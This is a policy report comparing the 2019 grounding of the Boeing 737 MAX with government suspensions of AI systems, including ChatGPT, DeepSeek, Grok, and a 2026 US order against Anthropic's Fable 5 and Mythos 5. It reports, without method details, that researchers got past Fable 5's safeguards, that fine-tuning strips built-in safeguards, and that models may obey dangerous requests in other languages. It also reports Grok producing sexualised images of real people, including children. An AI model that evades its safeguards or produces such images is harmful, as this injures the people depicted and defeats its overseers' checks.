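# Coordinating AI suspensions across borders: lessons from the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

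## Why did China and Europe ground the 737 MAX before the United States?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, which means they barred all 737 MAX jets from flying until the safety concern was resolved. China did so first, on 11 March, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing designed the aircraft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it, waited until 13 March.

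Governments face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. People in many countries use AI systems built by a company in one country. A government that thinks such a system is unsafe has to decide whether to suspend it alone or wait for the developer's own government to act. Aviation has had written rules for the equivalent choice about aircraft since the 1940s, and the grounding of the 737 MAX in March 2019 was a hard test of them.

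### Who decides whether an aircraft may fly

International aviation law divides responsibility for an aircraft's airworthiness between two countries. The state of design has authority over the organisation that designed the aircraft type. For the 737 MAX this is the United States, whose regulator, the FAA, approves the design by issuing a type certificate and supervises it for as long as the aircraft are in service. The state of registry is the country where an individual aircraft is registered. It issues the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, without which the aircraft cannot legally fly abroad. An Air China 737 MAX therefore flies on a Chinese certificate, even though American officials did much of the engineering review behind it.

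Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the state of design must send every state of registry "mandatory continuing airworthiness information". *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), Brazil's paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), explains that this information covers anything generally applicable that the state of design has found necessary for the type's continuing airworthiness and safe operation. It usually arrives as an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, change it or stop flying it. The state of registry then either adopts the information directly or assesses it and takes appropriate action.

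Most countries adopt another country's judgment of whether an airliner is safe. Only a handful have both an aircraft industry and an agency able to make that judgment themselves, Claims Journal reported during the crisis. But even a country that follows another's lead makes its own decision. In June 1979 the FAA suspended the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after a crash in Chicago, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority then suspended the certificates of British DC-10s. A minister told Parliament that the aircraft would not fly again until the British authority was itself satisfied (Hansard, 1979).

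A state of registry controls the certificates of its own aircraft, so it can suspend them without waiting for an order from the state of design.

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention governs visiting aircraft. A country must recognise a visiting aircraft's airworthiness certificate, issued by the country where the aircraft is registered, if the requirements for that certificate meet or exceed the minimum airworthiness standards set under the Convention, which are in Annex 8. Without such a rule, an airline would need a separate technical approval from every country it served.

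Bilateral agreements go further and cover the approval of designs and products. In an old circular, the US Department of Transportation described them as technical agreements, distinct from trade agreements, under which each side accepts the other's test results and certificates. Manufacturers then don't have to repeat the whole certification for each importing country. The United States and China widened their agreement in October 2017 so that each authority could build on the other's approvals, including those for continued airworthiness (The Air Current, 2019). Boeing delivered Air China's first 737 MAX a week later. Such arrangements are generally called mutual recognition. They save a great deal of work, but a mistake by the first regulator can pass to the others.

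ICAO, the UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits states' oversight, does not ground aircraft. It does not certify aircraft designs or individual planes, so it has no certificate to withdraw.

### From 10 to 13 March 2019

The first crash had already exposed the software at fault. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when sensors indicated that it was too high. A single faulty sensor could set off repeated dives. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added a recovery procedure to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing reworked the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause up to 15 fatal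 crashes over the life of the fleet. A congressional committee published that analysis a year later.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. On 11 March China's aviation authority ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX 8 by six that evening, pending the results of the investigation. The order covered 96 aircraft, which was the largest national fleet and about a quarter of those delivered. Indonesia grounded its eleven aircraft nine hours later.

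The same day, the FAA told its foreign counterparts in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that the aircraft remained airworthy. The agency acknowledged that outside reports were comparing the two accidents, but wrote that it had received no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It also listed changes to MCAS, the suspect software, that it expected to make mandatory by April. That was only weeks away, and the agency saw no case for stopping flights in the meantime. The FAA counted 387 of the aircraft worldwide, of which 74 were on the US register, so another country was the state of registry for about four in five.

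On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and others suspended MAX flights, and that evening the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued two orders. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) suspended all flights of the two MAX models on the registers under its authority, except for a single ferry flight without passengers to a place where the aircraft could be repaired. EASA entered "None" in the box for a corresponding foreign directive, as there was no American order to adopt.

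That directive could not apply to aircraft registered abroad, so EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019) barred non-European airlines holding an EASA authorisation from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the EU.

Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said on 12 March that a grounding would be premature and that he would board a MAX himself. The next day, citing new information, he closed Canadian airspace to the plane. President Trump announced the American grounding later that day. The FAA's order applied to US airlines and to every MAX flight in US territory. The FAA said in a notice on 20 March that investigators had new information indicating "some similarities" between the accidents. The new information was a piece of wreckage and the first usable flight-track data, according to Claims Journal. The wreckage was a jackscrew, the part that sets the angle of the horizontal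 stabiliser, and its position matched a nose-down dive like Lion Air's.

Fifty-one other regulators acted before the FAA. Japan, Mexico and Russia issued their orders after it, on 14 March, so it is slightly unfair to call the agency the last to act, as news reports often do. By 18 March the whole delivered fleet was grounded.

### What each regulator wanted to know first

The US FAA and Europe's EASA had much the same public facts but responded differently to missing data. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it wanted data connecting the crashes before grounding it. EASA grounded it because, at that early stage, it "cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events."

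EASA gave further reasons: the available data resembled Lion Air's, two fatal accidents in under six months were unusual for so new an aircraft type, and EASA had no direct access to the investigation. ICAO's rules on accident investigation gave places to Ethiopia, as the state of registry and the country where the crash happened, and to the United States, as the state of design and manufacture. American investigators took part, with the FAA as technical adviser. EASA's director said that his agency was not involved. In *Safety of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Morano (2019), a French member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how it would change that, given that EU citizens were among the dead. EASA's lack of access helps explain why it did not wait. A regulator that expects to see the evidence within days has some reason to wait for it. EASA did not expect to, so waiting would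 have meant relying on the FAA to warn it of any danger.

The FAA's standard had some merit. Regulators do not normally ground a type after an unexplained crash, since most crashes have causes unrelated to the design, and the agency reversed itself once the physical evidence arrived. But the FAA had more evidence than the phrase "no data" suggested. It had its own December estimate of future crashes and had already decided that MCAS needed changing. American engineers had also recommended grounding the MAX immediately after the second accident, though this became known only in 2023. The foreign regulators made the better decision with less information. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, found that erroneous MCAS commands had caused the second crash.

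Other governments acted quickly partly because they had doubts about who was influencing the FAA. Boeing's chief executive had called Trump to vouch for the aircraft. In *After the Max*, the aviation lawyer Roncevert Ganan Almond interpreted the foreign groundings as a sign that other governments doubted the impartiality of the American system.

### Was China's order political?

China's decision to ground the 737 MAX early may have been partly political. Fortune (2019) quoted Chad Ohlandt, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who thought China wanted its regulator to have the FAA's "gold standard" reputation. Acting first, and being right, could help the regulator's standing. China and the United States were also in a trade dispute that involved aerospace.

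However, China also had a reason not to overrule the FAA publicly, because it wanted the FAA's approval for its own airliner, the C919. The Air Current described the 2017 agreement as a step towards getting that approval. China also had the most aircraft at risk, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that more than one of the authorities grounding the MAX had cited the Lion Air crash as a reason. Regulators without China's motives grounded the MAX on the same information, Indonesia within hours and Britain, a close American ally, the next day. Politics may have made the decision easier for Beijing, but the order can be explained without it.

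### Did the airspace bans break Article 33?

China's order applied to Chinese airlines, and nobody disputes that a state may act against aircraft on its own register. Europe's second directive and the outright airspace bans are harder cases because they applied to aircraft that another state still certified as airworthy. Two Turkish Airlines jets bound for Britain turned back in mid-flight. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* set out the objection that the bans appeared to contradict the duty to recognise certificates under Article 33.

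The objection has a precedent in a case that the FAA lost. When the agency suspended the DC-10's type certificate in June 1979, it also barred foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace. European regulators had suspended their own certificates, but they worked out an inspection programme and began restoring the certificates on 19 June. The FAA thought Europe's independent judgment "considerably risky" and kept the European aircraft out until 13 July. Several airlines sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for them in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981).

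The court held that a country may reject a foreign certificate only if the issuing state fell short of the minimum standards in Annex 8, which the FAA had never alleged. The FAA also could not rely on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency if it does not discriminate by nationality. The court read Article 9 as a power to keep out all aircraft when conditions on the ground make flying dangerous or intrusive, not as a response to doubts about one model.

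On that reading, the March 2019 bans look like breaches. EASA did not accuse any state of registry of substandard certification. The American order had the same problem, because it also applied to foreign aircraft in US territory.

Defenders of the bans could reply that an American court's interpretation does not bind Europe or Singapore. The court also did not decide whether a certificate that rests on the designer's national approval loses its basis when that approval fails, because the British had done additional checks of their own on the DC-10. That argument would apply more strongly to countries that had relied more heavily on the FAA's work on the MAX. However, the FAA had suspended the DC-10's type certificate in 1979 and did not suspend the MAX's, so EASA could not point to a withdrawn approval. EASA could instead say that it had restricted the airlines' permission to operate and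 left the certificates unchanged, but that defence seems weak to me because the whole reason for the restriction was airworthiness.

The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) provides the best reply. It announced that the agency would use Article 33 and Annex 8 themselves to restrict any foreign MAX whose state of registry did not require the redesigned version or an equally safe alternative. On this view, a known and uncorrected design flaw puts the certificate below the minimum standard, so a country can lawfully turn the aircraft away. But the country has to be willing to allege such a flaw, and in March 2019 EASA said only that the crashes might have a common cause.

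The bans were probably unlawful under the 1981 reading of Article 33, but this mattered very little because the entire fleet was grounded within a week, leaving no foreign flights to refuse. Article 33 has more force at the end of a grounding than at the start. The DC-10 dispute became serious because the Europeans wanted to resume flying before the United States would accept their flights.

### Getting the aircraft back into the air

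In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from countries including Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Singapore, published its findings on how the FAA had certified the MAX. Claims Journal reported that the panel criticised the American authorities for breaking their own rules and using outdated procedures, and found that they lacked the resources and expertise to vet the design changes implicated in the crashes. The FAA had also delegated key assessments of those changes to Boeing's own employees.

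This vindicated the foreign regulators' distrust, though they could not have known most of it in March. It was also awkward for them, because EASA too had approved the MAX in 2017. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, promised European legislators that the agency would keep the MAX grounded until it had satisfactory answers, whatever the FAA did. FlightGlobal's *Response to Max crashes will define Boeing* raised the possibility that this stance was a late admission that EASA should have looked harder the first time. By September 2019, Ky expected other authorities to want a second opinion on FAA approvals generally, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

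Airlines disliked the prospect of regulators approving aircraft separately. Alexandre de Juniac, then head of the International Air Transport Association, told Bloomberg that he wanted one authority to remain responsible for each aircraft type, with "the others following". Claims Journal reported that the association's safety chief warned that separate approvals could add years and hundreds of millions of dollars to future aircraft programmes.

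The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and required software changes, maintenance work and new pilot training before any aircraft flew again. Canada followed on 18 January 2021 and EASA on 27 January. According to Airport Technology, Ky told the European Parliament that the MAX had met EASA's four conditions, including a complete understanding of what had caused the accidents. Both authorities went beyond the American terms by letting pilots silence the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, when it goes off in error. Canadian officials had pressed for this in tense meetings with the FAA, whose experts thought it would create new risks. EASA also withheld approval for certain precision approaches. Australia simply accepted the FAA's requirements in February.

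China took much longer to return the MAX to service. Its regulator issued the directive that cleared the way for its return on 2 December 2021, 997 days after the grounding, according to Flightradar24's *The status of the 737 MAX around the world*. China Southern flew the first MAX back into service on 13 January 2023. An unnamed industry official had said in early 2020 that China meant to follow the FAA's lead. If politics shaped China's handling of the MAX, it is more likely to have affected this delay than the original grounding order, although the pandemic makes the delay hard to interpret too.

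### When the state of design moved first

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Alaska grounded its MAX 9s that day. On 6 January, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded about 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. On 7 January, EASA required the same inspections for affected aircraft under its jurisdiction. The FAA cleared the inspected aircraft to fly on 24 January, and Alaska returned its first ones to service two days later.

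This is how Annex 8 is meant to work, with the state of design issuing an order and other regulators adopting it. The FAA may well have learned from 2019, but it also had a much easier case, because the accident happened in the United States, the aircraft landed, and the hole was plainly visible.

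## How have governments suspended AI systems, and did other countries follow?

AI has no formal state of design, but one government usually has legal power over the company that built a system. This report calls that country the developer's home state, and every other country where people use the system a host state. A suspension is a government order, or a company's compliance with one, that takes an AI system out of use in one country or everywhere. Host states acted first against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok. In June 2026 the United States, as the home state, acted first against two models made by Anthropic. That is, in principle, the preferred order in aviation, but the allies who lost access were angrier than anyone had been about the MAX.

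### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme.

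Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

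Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as a customer in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

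Americans at home could legally have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Aircraft are easier to suspend selectively, because each has its nationality painted on the fuselage and a regulator can ground only those on its own register. The two models were hosted, meaning that they ran on servers the provider controlled, and the provider could switch them off far more easily than it could sort their users by nationality.

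### What the government knew, and what it told Anthropic

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way past the safeguards. Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that other public models could do what the report described.

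In the letter, which Reuters also saw, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he did not give the facts behind that concern (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave more of the government's case in public. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused.

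There may have been another reason for the order. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks about the order.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the reported weakness was. The company later tested a range of weaker models, including a freely available Chinese one, and found that they could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic is not a neutral tester of its own product, but nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists made a similar argument in an open letter, and the government has published nothing to rebut it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee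 that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and credited the assessment to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the suspected Chinese access looks like a better explanation of the order than the weakness does.

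Acting early can still be reasonable. Europe's aviation regulator also grounded the MAX before it had proof, but it published its reasons the same day, so other regulators could weigh them. Commerce instead used a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China, but that a ban on all foreigners everywhere had no precedent.

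The legal basis was also doubtful. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, never the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, so it was an odd basis for excluding Canadians. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

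### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list held more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all of them American, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

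Four members of Congress, two from each party, had meanwhile asked Lutnick what criteria he would use for lifting the order and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether the department had held other developers' models to the same standard. A grounded airline knows what repair the regulator requires, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate what it needed to fix as it went along.

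Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick explained publicly that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new automated filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the US government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways past those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

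All of those specific commitments were to the US government. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access to Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted.

### What the allies were told

No public account of the episode mentions the US government consulting or even notifying a foreign regulator before the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so at least one foreign body had relevant evidence and was an obvious one to ask. Kessler's testimony makes a private consultation look unlikely, because he told the committee that a letter of this kind did not need formal sign-off even from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In March 2019, by contrast, the FAA sent its foreign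 counterparts a notice explaining why it thought the MAX could keep flying.

Allied governments appear to have learned of the order when Anthropic announced the shutdown. Two days later, the European Commission was still working out what it meant for European users. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that such models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that contingency measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was not a security risk. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

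Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call for countries that depend on foreign technology (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

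Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought it would be a mistake to keep relying on so few suppliers.

No other government followed the United States in 2026. Anthropic had already switched the models off everywhere, which left other governments nothing to suspend, and they showed no wish to suspend them. Host countries wanted the models back, whereas in 2019 they had wanted the MAX grounded while its home regulator kept it flying. They were slow to get full access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

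### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the first prominent suspension of a chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante cited a data breach ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

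The American government did not suspend ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI by July, partly over data security, but by then ChatGPT was available in Italy again. No other European authority followed Italy, even though all of them enforce the same regulation. Several asked the Garante for its findings or opened inquiries, and in April they set up a joint task force. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so no single national authority was in charge of its case and each could decide for itself.

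The Garante published a list of conditions in April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It offered that form across the EU, so people in countries that had never suspended ChatGPT also got some of the benefit.

### Italy, South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

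DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which sent its own questions the day after the Italian order. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and on 15 February it suspended new downloads on the commission's advice. Existing users kept the app, and the website still worked. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and that the data sent to a ByteDance affiliate included the text of users' prompts. The Italian order had no end date, but Korean downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

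China did not suspend the chatbot, and its foreign ministry said that Beijing never required companies to collect data illegally. Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek within a week of Italy, but only for government bodies. They were worried about the security of their own officials' secrets, so it is hard to argue that they followed the Garante. All these measures had limited reach because DeepSeek publishes its models' trained parameters, and anyone who had downloaded them could run the models without the company.

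### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, users were using it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which then appeared publicly on X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under its rules on prohibited online content, and Malaysia blocked it the next day under its communications law.

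Malaysia had its own reasons to act, as well as its neighbour's example. Its regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, and found from their replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The Philippines imposed a block within the week.

The US federal government took no step to suspend Grok. That same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. But California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Britain and the EU also investigated but did not block the service.

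On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and applied them to all users. The Philippines lifted its block about a week later, Malaysia on 23 January, and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that the fixes held.

### The four cases compared

| System and suspending state | Dates | Legal ground | Evidence | What the home state did | Who followed | What ended it |
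|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (United States) | 12–30 June 2026; Mythos 5 partly back on 26 June | National security, under export-control law | A reported way past the safeguards; suspected Chinese access; no published assessment | Issued the order | Nobody; Anthropic had shut the models down worldwide | A new filter and commitments to the US government |
| ChatGPT (Italy) | 30 March–28 April 2023 | Privacy, under the GDPR | A data breach, no clear legal basis for training, no age check | No suspension; a later consumer-protection inquiry | Nobody; other authorities opened inquiries | OpenAI met the Garante's conditions |
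| DeepSeek (Italy, South Korea) | Italy from 30 January 2025; South Korea 15 February–28 April 2025 | Privacy, under each country's data law | Inadequate answers in Italy; data transfers without consent in South Korea | No suspension; China defended its record | No clear follower; Taiwan and Australia restricted official use on security grounds | South Korea: a revised privacy policy. Italy: no end date |
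| Grok (Indonesia, Malaysia) | Indonesia 10 January–1 February 2026; Malaysia 11–23 January 2026 | Unlawful content, under online-content and communications law | Sexualised images of real people, visible on X | No federal suspension; California investigated | The Philippines | New limits on image editing and assurances from X |

Of the four cases, only the suspension of Grok was clearly followed by another country. It was also the one in which any regulator could see the evidence without requesting it. Regulators were in roughly the same position with the MAX, because two similar crashes were public knowledge. With ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the companies held much of the evidence, and other authorities chose to ask questions first.

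Whether other countries follow a suspension depends at least as much on its legal grounds. The aviation regulators who grounded the MAX all feared that it might crash, whereas AI regulators often have different concerns from one another. A country with a different data law can adopt little of a privacy finding made under the GDPR, and the ChatGPT case suggests that even a shared law may not be enough. Rules on content vary with local ideas of decency, but sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, which probably made it easier for countries to agree about Grok. National security is the hardest ground to share, because each government decides for itself who is a threat. The US order treated British and Canadian users as possible routes to an adversary, and the British government could hardly adopt that reasoning about its own citizens.

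The main legal ground in each of the four cases was something other than safety in the aviation sense, meaning a defect that is equally dangerous wherever people use the product. The Fable 5 case came closest, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is the same in every country, and Britain's institute was equipped to test for it. Other governments could have checked a published finding about the safeguards and decided whether to act, but Commerce instead issued a rule about the nationality of users, which gave them nothing to check.

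## Could countries rely on one another's decisions to suspend an AI system?

European Union members can now rely on one another's suspensions, at least in law. Since August 2026, one member's suspension of an AI system can become binding on all the others. The EU, the United States and China have no such procedure between them, so each has to judge for itself whether the evidence for another's suspension was good and whether the reasons apply at home.

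### Which country would be the state of design?

An airliner's state of design is easy to identify because one organisation is responsible for the type, but an AI product can involve companies in several countries. For example, a Californian company might train a model and run it on servers in Ireland. A cloud company in Seattle might resell access to it, and a French firm might fine-tune it for hospitals by training it further on the firm's own data. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, treats the developer, the deployer, the user and the fine-tuner as separate roles because each can undermine safety controls in a different way.

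The developer's home state is the best candidate for an AI system's state of design, because that role requires legal power over the people who can diagnose and repair a fault, and they mostly work for the developer. A country that hosts the servers, such as Ireland, could order them to shut down, but the developer could move the traffic elsewhere, and Irish officials would have learned little about the model. A reseller can cut off its own customers but usually can't retrain the model.

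If the French firm's fine-tuning caused the fault in the hospital version, American officials have no special insight into it, and France is the better home state. Similarly, in aviation, a company that designs a change to an existing airliner gets a supplemental type certificate and is responsible for the change, while the original manufacturer is responsible for the rest. Responsibility would be harder to divide for AI, because fine-tuning can alter the same parameters that the developer trained, and it may take weeks to establish whose work introduced the fault.

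Annex 8 also requires the state of design to send safety information to every state where that type of aircraft is registered, but no treaty places a similar duty on the home state of an AI developer.

### How far an order reaches

A hosted model's home country has more power over it than the FAA had over the MAX. Most MAX jets were registered abroad, and the FAA could not ground those outside American airspace. The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to a worldwide shutdown within hours.

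A host state's order normally takes effect only within its borders. The provider blocks local users, a few of whom get round the block with a virtual private network, and users abroad keep their access. An order sometimes has a wider effect because the company prefers to change its product for everyone, as X did with Grok.

No government can recall an open-weight model. The home state can make the developer take down the official download and stop releasing new versions. A host state can order websites and cloud companies on its territory to remove the model, and can forbid local businesses to use it. Neither state's orders remove the copies that people have already downloaded. Countries keep registers of aircraft, but nobody keeps a register of these copies.

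Fine-tuning makes control harder still. Ansari finds that it removes a model's built-in safeguards, although controls on the platform running the model can survive. EU lawmakers have recognised the difference between the two kinds of release. A recital on AI-made sexual images in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that providers who keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface, could track misuse. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system.

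When a home state suspends a hosted model, foreign governments have no real choice about whether to rely on that decision, because their citizens lose access regardless. They have a choice only when the home state has left the model running or has let it return. With an open-weight model, every country has to act for itself, and the home state's decision is useful mainly as a warning.

### Accepting an approval and accepting a suspension

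Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges countries to accept certain foreign approvals, but not foreign groundings. After China grounded the MAX, other regulators chose to ground it too.

Approvals ought to be harder for a second regulator to accept than suspensions. An approval is a claim that the whole product meets the requirements, so the second regulator has to trust the full range of tests behind it. A suspension can rest on one fault, so the regulator may only need to reproduce one failure. Wrongly accepting an approval also exposes a country's people to a dangerous product, whereas wrongly accepting a suspension deprives them of a useful one for a while.

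Doubts about a government's motives make its suspensions hard for other countries to accept. A government may gain from suspending a foreign competitor's product. It may also, as with Fable 5, aim the order at foreigners whose own governments would have to recognise it.

Governments currently have few approvals of AI models to recognise, though they could recognise one another's test results. The American testing framework, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is voluntary and concerns hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The EU does not require a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task).

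To rely on a foreign test result, a regulator needs to know that the test means the same thing in both countries. It also needs to see the evidence, but publishing a working method of defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help attackers. Regulators could still exchange those details privately. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

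Finally, the regulator has to trust its foreign counterpart, and events in autumn 2026 made that harder. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

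The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But British access depends on the companies' goodwill, and the episode showed that Washington can interrupt it. EASA was in a similar position in March 2019, when it had no direct access to the crash investigation. A host state that can't see the evidence must either trust the home state or suspend the system based on suspicion.

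### How far joint testing had got by late 2026

The main forum for common tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where DeepSeek is based, is not a member.

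The Singapore AI Safety Institute described the network's first joint test as a "proof-of-concept" in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. MeriTalk reported that the topics included general academic knowledge and the model's tendency to invent facts.

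A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, so a regulator in Nairobi may not be able to rely much on a good result from London.

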